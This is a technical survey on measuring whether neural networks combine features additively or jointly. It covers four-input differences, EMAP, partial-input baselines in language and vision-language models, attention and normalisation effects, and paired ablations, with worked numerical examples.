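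The result depends on which combinations the experimenter holds out. In the hardest version, each feature value points to category 1 or category 2, and the training set omits every case in which the first feature points to category 2 and the second to category 1. Three kinds of case remain. In context 1, where the first feature decides the category, two of the three belong to category 1. In context 2, where the second feature decides, two of the three belong to category 2. Guessing from the context alone is therefore right two-thirds of the time in training, but this shortcut is always wrong on the held-out cases.

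Kernel models got either all or none of the held-out cases right, depending on how strongly they encoded pairs compared with single features and whole combinations. With fewer combinations held out, so that the context predicted only 9/16 of the training answers, a much wider range of models succeeded. The choice of held-out cases can cause a failure on the hardest version that looks like an inability to combine features jointly.

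### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then tested convolutional networks on handwritten digits. They also tested vision transformers and residual networks, which are convolutional networks with connections that skip layers, on small photographs. Each input consisted of two or three images, either on top of each other or shifted apart, and the category of each image determined its hidden value.

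The networks mostly behaved as the theory predicts. On the addition task, their average outputs for new pairs were roughly proportional to the correct sums but too small. The distortion shrank when the training set included more combinations and when the images were further apart. Convolutional networks encode nearby digits more jointly because their filters cover small areas. Adding fully connected layers to these networks made their responses to new pairs less accurate. On the context task, all three kinds of network did better than chance when the researchers held out few combinations and worse than chance on the hardest version. On this task, a sum of terms for the values and pairs in the training data generally explained more than 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' average responses.

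These averages do not show how much images of the same category vary. The theory also does not predict the exact size of the distortion. The hidden features of the convolutional networks changed substantially during training, which the kernel theory does not account for.

Such feature learning can also produce behaviour that the theory rules out. When ReLU networks with small starting weights learned addition from pairs containing −4 or 4, their outputs were correct for all the new pairs in between. They departed further from the theory on a task in which six items belong to two hidden groups and the network decides whether two items are in the same group. If it learns that A matches B and B matches C, it should conclude that A matches C. This task has the same structure as exclusive-or, so no sum of single-item terms can solve it. Kernel models failed on new pairs, but ReLU networks with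 small starting weights succeeded. Their hidden units developed identical weights for items in the same group, so what they learned about one item applied to the others.

People can respond to new pairs in a similar way. *How do we generalize?* (Taylor, Cortese and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Shanks and Darby in which participants learned which foods caused an allergic reaction. Foods had one effect when eaten alone and the opposite effect when eaten together. Participants learned that foods A and B each caused a reaction alone, then had to predict the effect of eating both without having seen that pair. Some predicted a reaction, as an additive rule would. Others predicted that the pair was safe, because they had noticed the reversal with other foods. To test a network for a joint rule, the training data likewise need other examples from which it could learn the rule, since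 the rule cannot be learned from A and B alone.

Networks have also failed on new combinations in more recent tests. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained networks to read Roman numerals from 1 to 999, a range in which M appears only in CM (900). On numerals from 1000 to 3999, which put M in new positions, the networks scored 0%, compared with 96–97% when training and test numerals came from the whole range. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) finds that networks consistently encode information in separable parts, and discusses why earlier studies nevertheless found them poor at handling new combinations. For example, networks that had seen the word "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object. One explanation the paper considers is that networks develop separable codes only for the combinations they have seen in training.

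### Rules and similarity to examples

An earlier protocol trained networks on different selections from the same four combinations. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) adapted it from psychology in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* to test whether a network bases its answer on the one feature that matters ("rule-based") or on overall similarity to training examples ("exemplar-based"). Suppose all red shapes are "dax", all blue shapes are "fep", and the test input is always a red circle.

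| Training condition | Training examples | Answer from the colour rule | Answer from similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Red square (dax), blue circle (fep) | Colour and shape fit equally well | Tie |
| Zero-shot | Red square (dax), blue square (fep) | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Red square (dax), blue square (fep), blue circle (fep) | Dax | Tie |

Zero-shot training alone cannot separate generalisation by rule from generalisation by similarity. The test input is a red circle and no training example is a circle, so the closest match is the red square, which shares its colour. A learner that relies on similarity therefore gives the same answer as one that follows the rule. Partial exposure adds a blue circle to the training examples, which shows that shape does not decide the label, because squares and circles can both be "fep". But for a learner that relies on similarity,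 the red circle now resembles the red square in colour and the blue circle in shape.

The protocol has two measures, both based on accuracy on the held-out combination:

feature-level bias = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar-versus-rule score = accuracy after zero-shot training − accuracy after partial exposure.

The first measure is positive if the network relies more on the feature that determines the label and negative if it relies more on the other one. The second measure is near 0 for a rule-based learner and higher for an exemplar-based one.

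On points in a plane, linear classifiers scored close to 0 on the second measure, a similarity-based method scored high, and small neural networks fell in between. The researchers also trained a recurrent network to classify film reviews by sentiment, with the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. Its accuracy was 84% after zero-shot training but 30% after partial exposure, which gives a score of 0.54. Accuracy after cue conflict was 20%, so the word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment.

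Residual networks of different sizes, trained on photographs of faces, gave similar results for six pairs of features. As a result, when the task was to recognise men, leaving all blond women out of the training data raised accuracy on blond men from 60% to 75%. Partial exposure also creates a correlation of 0.58 between the two features, but this did not explain the drop in accuracy, because other mixtures of training examples with the same correlation gave accuracy close to the zero-shot level.

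*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs in weights* (2022) applied the partial exposure test to language models, using examples placed in the prompt. A model with 70 billion parameters generalised partly by rule, while one with 1 billion relied entirely on similarity. Much stronger models have appeared since.

The exemplar-versus-rule score does not measure additivity. For example, let a = 1 stand for red and b = 1 for circle, and let positive outputs mean "dax". The additive function −1 + 2a − 3b labels all three partial-exposure examples correctly, with outputs of 1 for the red square, −1 for the blue square and −4 for the blue circle. But it mislabels the red circle, with an output of −2. An additive network can therefore look exemplar-based because it gives shape too much weight. A memorisation leak can have the same effect. In Lippl and Stachenfeld's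 analysis of partial exposure, a kernel model with S = 0.5 outputs 1 for the held-out input, the same magnitude as for the trained examples. With S = 0.4, the output is only 0.47, so noise can more easily reverse the label. Recording the four logit differences as well as the accuracy would help separate these cases.

### Choosing which combinations to hold out

An experimenter who controls the training data can hold out a block containing every combination of at least two values of one feature with at least two of the other, so that four-input differences inside the block involve only new pairs. In the addition example with m = 2/3, the outputs for 3 + 3, 3 + 2, 2 + 3 and 2 + 2 are 4, 3.33, 3.33 and 2.67. Their difference is 0, whereas the difference with references of 0 was −2. Under the theorem, differences inside the block are zero for every task with two features, while differences that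 mix new and trained pairs reveal the leak. A clearly nonzero difference inside the block means the network's response to new pairs is joint.

That conclusion depends on the assumption about similarity, which real features often violate. Orange looks more like red than like blue, so a network may treat an orange square partly as a red one. Lippl and Stachenfeld reduced this problem by randomly reassigning the image categories to the hidden values ten times. In simulations with random similarities, individual models could be far from additive on new inputs, but the average over 100 models was close to additive.

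Before training, the experimenter should calculate how well each feature alone predicts the answer in the remaining data, since the network may rely on a strong predictor alone. It also helps if the correct outputs for the held-out pairs occur elsewhere in training. *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks* (2025) describes a network with two binary outputs that produces only output combinations from its training data, so it fails when the correct combination is new. The same paper reports that the chance of learning the correct solution falls sharply as the number of unseen combinations grows, so the experiment should be repeated with blocks of different sizes.

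A second network trained on all the combinations can serve as a control. If it gives the correct output for the withheld block and the first network does not, the architecture can represent the rule, and the first network failed because it was not trained on those examples.

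## Withholding an image, a premise or another whole part of the input

Some inputs consist of a few large parts, such as an image and a question about it. A partial-input test withholds one of these parts and measures how well a network still performs the task. An experimenter can train a new network on only the remaining part to see how much that part reveals about the answer. The experimenter can also remove the withheld part from an existing network's input to see how that network responds without it.

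Natural language inference is a common example. A network reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open (neutral). The SNLI dataset contains 570,000 such pairs. Paid workers wrote a hypothesis for each label, and their choice of words often reveals the label. As a result, a RoBERTa model trained on the hypotheses alone reached 70% accuracy, compared with 91% for one trained on both sentences.

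Researchers often infer too much from such tests. If accuracy stays high without a part, that does not show that networks trained on the full input ignore it. Accuracy that falls to chance does not rule out a shortcut in the data, meaning a pattern that predicts the label without the reasoning the task is supposed to require.

### High accuracy without the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, tested whether the RoBERTa model trained on both sentences used the premise. They chose examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. They then edited each premise by hand to change the correct label, leaving the hypothesis as it was. For example, the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert" contradicts the original premise, in which she walks an ox through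 a green field, but follows from the edited premise, in which the ox carries her across the Sahara. A model that ignores the premise must give both pairs the same label.

They edited 50 SNLI examples for each of the six possible label changes. The full-input network labelled 76–90% of the edited pairs correctly for five of the changes, but only 42% when the label changed from neutral to entailment. On 300 edited examples from a related task, in which a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely, it labelled about 75% correctly. The network therefore used the premise in most cases, even though the hypothesis alone would often have been enough to predict the original label.

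These edits do not show whether the network combines the sentences jointly. A network that adds one amount for the premise and another for the hypothesis can also change its answer when the premise changes. Each edit supplies only two of the four inputs needed for the test, and the other two pair the same premises with a second hypothesis. "The girl is in a green field" would work, because it follows from the original premise and contradicts the edited one. The change of premise then has opposite effects on the two hypotheses, so a network whose logit difference between entailment and contradiction is additive cannot label all four inputs correctly.

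### Shortcuts that only the full input contains

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a pattern that tests of either sentence alone can't detect. They added a code word to each premise (A, C or E) and another to each hypothesis (B, D or F), and the two words together determine the label.

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
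|---|---|---|---|
| A in premise | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
| C in premise | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral |
| E in premise | Neutral | Contradiction | Entailment |

Every code word occurs once with each label, so one word alone gives no information about the label. A network trained on the nine pairs of code words would perform perfectly when given both words and at chance when either was missing, without learning anything about inference.

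An additive network cannot get all nine pairs right either. In such a network, each word adds its own amount to each label's logit. The sum of the correct labels' logits over the whole table includes each of these amounts exactly once. If we replace every correct label with a wrong one, changing entailment to neutral, neutral to contradiction, and contradiction to entailment, the new sum also includes each amount exactly once. The two sums are therefore equal, so the correct labels' logits cannot all be larger than those of the wrong labels that replaced them.

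Feng and colleagues also found a pattern in the real SNLI data that a hypothesis-only test misses. A classifier based on the language model BERT was right on 70.1% of examples when it saw only the hypothesis. Adding the last noun of the premise raised this to 74.6% and reduced the number of errors by 15%. In one example, the word "camera" was enough to change the label of "The young boy is crying" from entailment to contradiction, probably because people in the training data usually smile at cameras. The extra noun therefore carries information about the label, but an additive network might be able to use much of it.

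### EMAP and the closest additive predictor

Hessel and Lee (2020), in *Does my multimodal model learn cross-modal interactions?*, test for joint combination more directly. Their method, empirical multimodally-additive function projection (EMAP), removes the interaction between text and image from a trained network's scores. For a set of N text-image pairs, it works as follows:

1. Run the network on every text with every image, which gives N² scores for each class.
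2. For each text, average the scores over all images.
3. For each image, average the scores over all texts.
4. Average all N² scores.
5. For each original pair, add the text's average to the image's average and subtract the overall average.
6. Compare the accuracy of these new scores with that of the original ones.

Suppose a network scores the mood of social media posts, where a positive score means happy. The dataset contains two happy posts, "Lovely weather!" with a sunny photo and "Staying in bed today" with a photo of a storm. EMAP needs the network's scores for these two posts and for the two pairs made by swapping their photos.

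| | Sunny photo | Storm photo | Average for text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Lovely weather!" | 6 | −2 | 2 |
| "Staying in bed today" | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Average for image | 2 | 0 | 1 (overall) |

The new score is 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 for the first post and 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 for the second. The network classifies both posts correctly, but its additive version misclassifies the second.

EMAP lowered the first score from 6 to 3. In general, the amount it removes from a pair is the average of the four-input differences between that pair and all N² combinations. Here the difference is 6 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 12 when both text and image change, and zero for the other three combinations, which gives an average of 3. The amounts removed from the four cells are 3, −3, −3 and 3, which add up to zero in every row and column. This is why no other additive predictor comes closer in total squared error. (The paper's formula for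 the prediction adds the overall average, but its algorithm correctly subtracts it.)

The number of runs grows quickly, from 4 for two pairs to 250,000 for 500. For large datasets, Hessel and Lee recommend applying the method to random samples of about 500 pairs.

The first test of EMAP used artificial data. Each example had two random vectors, one standing in for each modality, and the label depended on whether their dot product was positive, which is an entirely joint rule. A support vector machine with a polynomial kernel, which can multiply features, was right 99.6% of the time, but only 49.4% after EMAP. A neural network's accuracy fell from 99.0% to 53.8%.

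They also tested LXMERT, a transformer that answers questions about images, on two datasets whose designers had balanced the questions to make the images necessary. Keeping only the separate contributions of question and image lowered its accuracy from 70.3% to 40.5% on VQA2 and from 60.3% to 41.0% on GQA. Those contributions were still useful, since always giving the most common answer would have scored 23.4% and 18.1%.

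The results differed on seven tasks that nobody had balanced this way. The table compares a linear model, the best model that could combine text and image jointly, and that same model after EMAP. Higher scores are better, but the measures differ between tasks.

| Task | Linear model | Best joint model | After EMAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram: purpose of the post | 90.4 | 91.3 | 91.1 |
| Instagram: semiotic relation of image and caption | 72.8 | 74.4 | 74.2 |
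| Instagram: contextual relation of image and caption | 80.9 | 81.5 | 81.3 |
| Twitter: what the image adds to the text | 51.3 | 53.4 | 51.0 |
| Reddit: more popular of two posts | 63.7 | 64.2 | 64.1 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 600 posts | 75.6 | 75.5 | 75.9 |
| Twitter: sentiment, about 4,000 posts | 76.1 | 80.9 | 80.7 |

On the larger sentiment dataset, the joint model beat the linear one by almost five points and kept nearly all of this advantage after EMAP. The gain must therefore have come from nonlinear processing within the text, within the image, or both, rather than from interactions between text and image.

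The model and its additive version chose the same class in more than 95% of cases on every task except the one about what the image adds. On that task they agreed in 85.5% of cases, but two copies of the model trained from different random seeds agreed in only 75.5%. Removing the interaction therefore changed fewer predictions than retraining with a different seed, although it lowered the score by 2.4 points.

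Unchanged accuracy after EMAP does not prove that a network is additive, because the logits can contain an interaction that does not affect accuracy. Hessel and Lee note that thresholding an additive score can reproduce 14 of the 16 possible rules for one binary text feature and one binary image feature. With three binary features of each kind, it could not reproduce any of more than five million random logical rules. The mean square of the amounts EMAP removes from the logits would measure the interaction even when accuracy does not change.

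### Mismatched pairs as unfamiliar inputs

Most of the text-image pairs that EMAP scores do not occur in the data. With 500 posts, 249,500 of the 250,000 pairs join a text to another post's image. If the network was trained only on real posts, training may not have determined its scores for these pairs.

In the weather example, suppose a second network also scores the real posts 6 and 2, but scores each swapped pair 4 instead of −2. This network is additive, since 6 − 4 − 4 + 2 = 0, so EMAP leaves its scores unchanged. EMAP lowers only the first network's accuracy, although the two networks differ only in how they extrapolate to the swapped pairs. A drop in accuracy therefore does not necessarily mean that fitting the real data requires an interaction.

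The artificial test has a similar problem. The researchers kept only pairs of vectors whose dot product was above 0.25 or below −0.25. Only about 1% of pairs of random 100-dimensional unit vectors do, so nearly all the mismatched pairs were unlike any the models had seen in training. EMAP still gave the right answer, but the correct rule was known and also applied to those pairs.

How unusual a mismatched pair is depends on the task. "What colour is the bus?" makes little sense with a photo of a kitchen, whereas "Is there a bus?" has a correct answer for every photo. LXMERT was also trained earlier to judge whether a text and an image belong together, which may have made mismatched pairs less unusual as inputs. An experimenter can reduce the problem by pairing each question only with images it could apply to, or by reporting the interaction separately for plausible and implausible pairs.

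### Questions answered without the image

By 2026, vision-language models, which process images and text together, could answer many benchmark questions without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and two of Google's Gemini models on six benchmarks of questions about images or videos. They removed the visual input but kept the full prompt, including the instruction to use an image or video. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their original accuracy. The average for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99% and was highest for medical questions.

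This measure includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, which had four answer options per question, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its original accuracy. Random guessing would score 25%, so the model kept only 45% of its accuracy above chance. Results also varied between models. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply that Gemini-3-Pro kept slightly less than half of its original accuracy on two of the medical and biological benchmarks.

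The models rarely pointed out that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues wrote 200 questions about non-existent images, in categories from X-rays to licence plates. On average, the models confidently described visual details in more than 60% of their answers. When the prompt also included an instruction to rely on the visual evidence, most models described such details in 90–100% of their answers. Gemini-3-Pro reported a specific Texas licence plate number, and GPT-5 wrote a normal chest X-ray report. The researchers call such descriptions mirages.

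They also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large benchmark about chest X-rays. On a held-out test set, it outperformed all the large vision-language models they compared it with, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. This is strong evidence that the questions contain shortcuts, but it does not show that the larger models used the same shortcuts or ignored the X-rays they were given.

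With the image removed, GPT-5.1 was less accurate on all three benchmarks tested when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the prompt was unchanged. On MMMU-Pro, the model did better with the unchanged prompt in 23 subject categories, worse in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model reasons differently when it behaves as if an image were present. However, the new prompt also asked for a written reason, which may have contributed to the drop. Either way, accuracy without the image can depend on the prompt, so removing the image does not by itself define a single test condition.

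To compare models on questions that require vision, the researchers removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This left 23–26% of each benchmark. On the remaining questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% with the images, compared with 61.5% on the full set.

A score of 15.4% is below the 20% expected from guessing among five options, which may be because the researchers kept questions whose text had led the models to wrong answers. If a model adds evidence from the text to evidence from the image, it can answer these questions correctly only when the image outweighs the misleading text. The low score is therefore compatible with additive combination, and the remaining questions are a biased test of vision.

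### Why training permits such answers

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, give two reasons why ordinary training does not prevent these answers. The first concerns how little a network may gain by using the image. The lowest loss possible without the image exceeds the lowest loss possible with it by I(A; V | Q), the information that image V adds about answer A once the question Q is known. If a question alone makes one of two answers 90% likely and the image settles it, this gap is

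−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 = 0.33.

The gap would be 0.69 if the question gave no clue to the answer, and zero if the question determined it. When the gap is small, training rewards the network only weakly for using the image.

The other reason is that normal training data contain no missing or mismatched images, so the loss does not depend on how the network responds to them. Similarly, the loss does not depend on the weights for a colour that never occurs.

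The researchers showed the model Qwen2.5-VL-7B the same questions with three kinds of invalid image. It answered as if the image supported the question in 74% of cases with a black image, 38% with a wrong image from the same field and 24% with a wrong image from another field. These rates are probably too high, because another AI model judged the answers and tended to overcount such cases compared with human labels.

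A model can learn to reject blank images without learning to reject other invalid ones. After fine-tuning on valid images and on blank images that it had to reject, the model rejected every blank but accepted 92% of the wrong images from both sources, far more than before. Training on all three kinds of invalid image reduced the errors on all of them, but the model also refused valid images more often.

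Such training also makes blanks less suitable for measuring interactions. A model that has learned to decline whenever the image is blank gives much the same output for every question, whereas its output for a real image varies with the question. A test with blanks would therefore show a strong interaction even if the model were additive on all real images.

### No image, grey images and partly black images

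Other studies from 2026 compare several ways of removing visual information. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven open models on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in an image.

| Image | Accuracy across the seven models |
|---|---|
| Original | 94–98% |
| Half of the area black | 85–89% |
| Three-quarters of the area black | 76–81% |
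| Mixture of one-quarter image and three-quarters random noise | 54–75% |
| None | 50–57% |

Most models performed at chance without an image, so they clearly used the images. But many answers stayed the same when most of the picture was removed, perhaps because the rest of a scene makes some objects likely, as a kitchen worktop does a sink.

Lan and colleagues then added "unknown" as a possible answer. Qwen3-VL-32B gave that answer for 81% of the noisy images and 5% of the mostly black ones, but never when there was no image. Gemma-3-12B's rates were similar, at 78%, 9% and 0%. An experimenter who used only one of these conditions could conclude either that the models detect missing information or that they don't, depending on the condition.

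The researchers also blacked out only the object named in the question. On POPE images that had contained the object, the models still answered "yes" in 67–94% of cases. The outline of the blacked-out area may have revealed the object, because covering a whole rectangle around it lowered the range to 44–84%. Even where the answer stayed the same, the logit difference between "yes" and "no" often shrank, so accuracy did not capture the full effect of removing the object.

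*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports less striking results for newer models without images. It tested 20 models on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each with two possible answers. Accuracy ranged from 57% to 94% with the images and from 49% to 60% without them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Gemini-3.8-Flash fell from 93.5% to 55.2%, and GPT-6-Luna from 88.4% to 54.3%.

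Without the images, Gemini-3.8-Flash kept 59% of its accuracy by the measure that Asadi and colleagues used, but only 12% of its accuracy above chance. The difference from GPT-5.1's 45% on MMMU-Pro is probably due more to the questions than to the models, since several of the benchmarks in *HumanVQA* test fine visual details or relations between objects.

Kang and colleagues gave no image to models that accept text alone, and a uniform grey image to the eight models that require one. Their results therefore cannot separate the effect of the grey image from differences between the models. Testing the models that accept text alone under both conditions would help detect missingness bias from the grey image.

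Comparing the answers to individual questions is also inconclusive. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, count an answer as mirage-like if the model gives the same answer in similar words with and without the image. They acknowledge that this is only a rule of thumb, because the output alone does not show whether the model used the image. For example, a model might guess "yes" from the question when there is no image, but say "yes" when there is one because it sees the object. They propose that answers given without an image have two sources: patterns in the text, and false visual content that the model generates internally.

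### From redundancy to additivity

Retained accuracy measures redundancy, the extent to which the remaining input is enough to determine the correct answer, and not additivity. In the table below, t is 1 if the question is present and v is 1 if the image is present. The score is the logit of the correct answer minus that of the wrong one, so a positive score means the network is right.

| Score | Both | Question only | Image only | Neither | Right without the image? | Four-input difference |
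|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2t + 2v − 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | 0 |
| 2 max(t, v) − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | Yes | −2 |
| 2t + 2v − 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | No | 0 |
| 2tv − 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | No | 2 |

A network may or may not need the image, whether it combines its inputs additively or jointly. The studies above compare only the "both" and "question only" columns. An additivity test also needs a condition with only the image and one with neither input, and it should record the logit difference as well as the accuracy. The network, the answer options and the rest of the prompt must be the same in all four conditions. A sentence announcing that the image is missing should therefore appear in all of them or in none.

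Withholding the question is difficult because the question defines the task. Replacing both the image and the question with real alternatives is often better. For example, an experimenter could take one photo with a dog but no cat and another with a cat but no dog, and ask "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a cat?" about each. All four inputs are ordinary questions about ordinary photos, with the same two answer options.

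This design can also test for joint combination without blanks or any choice of output scale. Switching photos changes the correct answer from "yes" to "no" for one question and from "no" to "yes" for the other. In an additive network, the switch must move the logit difference in the same direction for both questions, so the network can answer at most three of the four question-photo pairs correctly. Accuracy above 75% over many complete sets of four therefore proves that the network combines question and image jointly.

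## Relating the response to the computation inside the network

A four-input difference compares outputs, and very different computations can produce the same outputs. A network can be additive even if all its hidden units respond to combinations of features. Two features can also interact without any unit responding specifically to their combination.

Take two binary features, a and b, and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(a + b − 1) and h₂ = ReLU(1 − a − b). The first unit is active only if both features are on, and the second only if both are off. The last two columns show two networks built from these units.

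| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | 1 + h₁ − h₂ | 1 − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Four-input difference | | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Like the earlier example ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(−a − b), the network 1 + h₁ − h₂ always outputs a + b but has no separate pathway for either feature. Each unit has an interaction of 1, and these cancel because h₂ is subtracted. If h₂ is set to zero, the output has an interaction of 1.

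The network 1 − h₂ computes OR. Its only hidden unit outputs zero whether one feature or both are on. The features interact because the unit cannot go below zero, so once one feature is on, switching on the second changes nothing.

### Estimating interactions from the weights

Tsang, Cheng and Liu estimate interactions from the network's weights, without running it on any inputs. Their method relies on their proof that interacting features must meet at a hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, they multiply two numbers. The first is computed from the sizes of the features' weights into the unit, using an average that is zero if any of these weights is zero, such as the minimum. The second is the unit's influence, which is computed from the absolute weights along all paths from the unit to the output and is an upper limit on how fast the output can change with the unit.

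In both networks above, every weight has size 1. The method therefore gives the additive network a score of 2, one for each unit, and the OR network a score of 1. It wrongly ranks the additive network higher because taking absolute values discards the signs that make the interactions cancel. It also ignores biases, so the unit ReLU(a + b + 10) scores 1 even though it is additive for binary features, because a + b + 10 is never negative.

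The method is fast because, at each unit, it sorts the features by weight and scores only the top two, the top three and so on. With 100 features, this gives 99 candidates per unit out of about 10³⁰ possible sets. Features whose separate effects pass through the same unit can falsely appear to interact. To prevent this, Tsang and colleagues add a small network for each single feature during training and penalise the weights of the main network. An experimenter who receives a trained network cannot make these changes, so the network's weights are more useful for choosing which features to test than for deciding whether they interact.

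### How attention couples tokens

An attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens, with weights that always add up to 1. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that this constraint prevents a single-layer transformer from acting as an additive model on sequences of varying length. Their additive model outputs a constant plus one term per token, where each term can depend on the token and its position.

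Suppose the input is the word "good" repeated k times. Every copy produces the same vector v and receives the same attention weight, 1/k, so the average is k × (1/k) × v = v. The token used to compute the model's answer is also "good". Nothing that reaches the rest of the network depends on k, so the output is the same for one copy as for ten. If "good" has a weight of 1.5, however, an additive score should rise from 1.5 for one copy to 3 for two and 4.5 for three.

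The result holds under these conditions:

- The transformer has no positional embeddings, the vectors that mark each token's place.
- It has no fixed start token, so a sequence can consist entirely of one repeated token.
- It reads its answer from the first token or, if each token can attend only to earlier ones and itself, from the last.
- It has to match the additive score on every sequence of 1 to C tokens, where C is at least 2.
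- At least one token has a nonzero weight at the second position or later.

The proof applies to any number of heads. It also extends to any number of layers, because every position still has the same vector after each layer, whatever the length.

Many real models do not meet these conditions. If a fixed start token receives the same attention score as "good", k copies of "good" get k/(k + 1) of the attention, which is 1/2, 2/3 and 3/4 for one, two and three copies. Later parts of the network could in principle turn this share into a count, and could use positional embeddings similarly. Leemann and colleagues argue that networks of reasonable size could not do this for every sequence, because the number of sequences grows exponentially with length. The theorem also does not cover inputs of fixed length. An attention head that gives each of three tokens a weight of 1/3 adds their vectors and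 divides by a constant, so the response to swapping one word for another can still be additive.

To test unmodified models, the researchers generated sequences of about 15 words from a vocabulary of ten and drew the labels from an additive rule. They then tested the trained networks on sequences that only repeated the word "perfect". Ordinary ReLU networks roughly followed the rule, but the outputs of BERT and GPT-2 models stayed almost constant as the sequence grew, and adding layers did not help. However, a random sequence almost never consists of one repeated word, so these test inputs were unlike the training data, and the transformers might fail less badly on typical sequences.

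### Two scores per token

Attention also explains why deleting a word can change the effects of the others. Suppose an attention head assigns weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to the words in "a great film". "Great" has a value of 6 and the other two words have values of 0, so the output is 3. Deleting "a" raises the weight on "great" to 2/3 and the output to 4. Without "great", the output is 0 whether or not "a" is present. The four-input difference for "a" and "great" is therefore 3 − 4 − 0 + 0 = −1, even though "a" has a value of 0.

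Leemann and colleagues propose a model with this behaviour, the Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model (SLALOM). It gives each token a value v and an importance s, and predicts the log-odds as

F = Σ αᵢ v(tᵢ), where αᵢ = exp(s(tᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(tⱼ)).

Adding the same number to every importance does not change the output, so the researchers fix the sum of the importances. If a network follows this formula exactly, inputs of one and two tokens are enough to find both scores. In the example, "great" alone gives 6, "film" alone gives 0, and "great film" gives 4. The share of "great" is (4 − 0)/(6 − 0) = 2/3, twice that of "film", so its importance is higher by ln 2 = 0.69. (The published proof gives this difference the wrong sign.) Finding the scores for a vocabulary of n tokens takes 2n − 1 runs. The calculation is sensitive to small errors, so in practice the researchers fit the scores to many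 short or shortened inputs.

When up to ten tokens were removed from real reviews, SLALOM predicted the change in output with up to 70% less squared error than the best competing method. Its main limitation is that its score is a weighted average, which must lie between the lowest and highest token values, so it can never score "not bad" above both "not" and "bad". SLALOM therefore describes how tokens share attention, but not how one word reverses the meaning of another. Replacing words instead of deleting them keeps the length fixed, but the attention shares may still shift if the replacements differ in importance from the originals.

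### How normalisation couples features

The rescaling that can restore a shrunken token vector also makes the effect of one feature depend on the others. Transformers usually rescale the vector before each attention or feedforward step and again before computing the logits. Some only divide it by its root mean square, while others use layer normalisation, which first subtracts the mean of the components.

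For example, suppose a vector has four components, where feature a adds 3 to the first, feature b adds 12 to the second, the third is always 4 and the fourth is always 0. The output is the first component divided by the root mean square of all four. With a alone, the root mean square is √((9 + 16)/4) = 2.5 and the output is 3/2.5 = 1.2. With both features, the root mean square is 6.5 and the output is 0.46. Without a, the output is 0. The four-input difference is 0.46 − 1.2 − 0 + 0 = −0.74, even though b adds nothing to the first component.

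The last normalisation before the logits divides all logit differences by the same positive number. If there are no bias terms, this division can create interactions in the logit differences but cannot change which answer scores highest. To measure how much normalisation contributes to the interactions, an experimenter can record the divisors on the full input and reuse them in the other three runs.

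### Ablating components one at a time and together

The same arithmetic applies to parts of the network. An experimenter ablates a component, such as an attention head, by replacing its output with zero, an average, or its value on another prompt. Subtracting the damage from ablating each of two components separately from the damage from ablating both together gives the four-input difference with its sign reversed. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) reports this quantity for pairs of components in a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

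| How two components combine | Damage from removing one | Damage from removing both | Joint damage minus the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| AND | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| OR | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Removing components one at a time misses OR pairs, in which either component is enough on its own. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, find such pairs by also restoring single connections in a run on an altered prompt. A connection that matters only when restored belongs to an OR, one that matters only when removed belongs to an AND, and one that matters both ways is additive. In GPT-2 small, OR connections came almost exclusively from components with the same function, while AND connections typically came from components with different functions.

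The sign of the result is easy to misread. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) ablates all 15 pairs of six attention heads in a small transformer that classifies sprays of particles from collisions. For one pair, the losses from removing each head alone add up to 2.244, but the loss from removing both is only 0.732. The paper calls this pair redundant, but if either head could replace the other, removing just one would cause little loss. At least one of the heads must have caused a loss of 1.122 or more when removed alone, so removing the other as well reduced the loss, which resembles AND more than OR.

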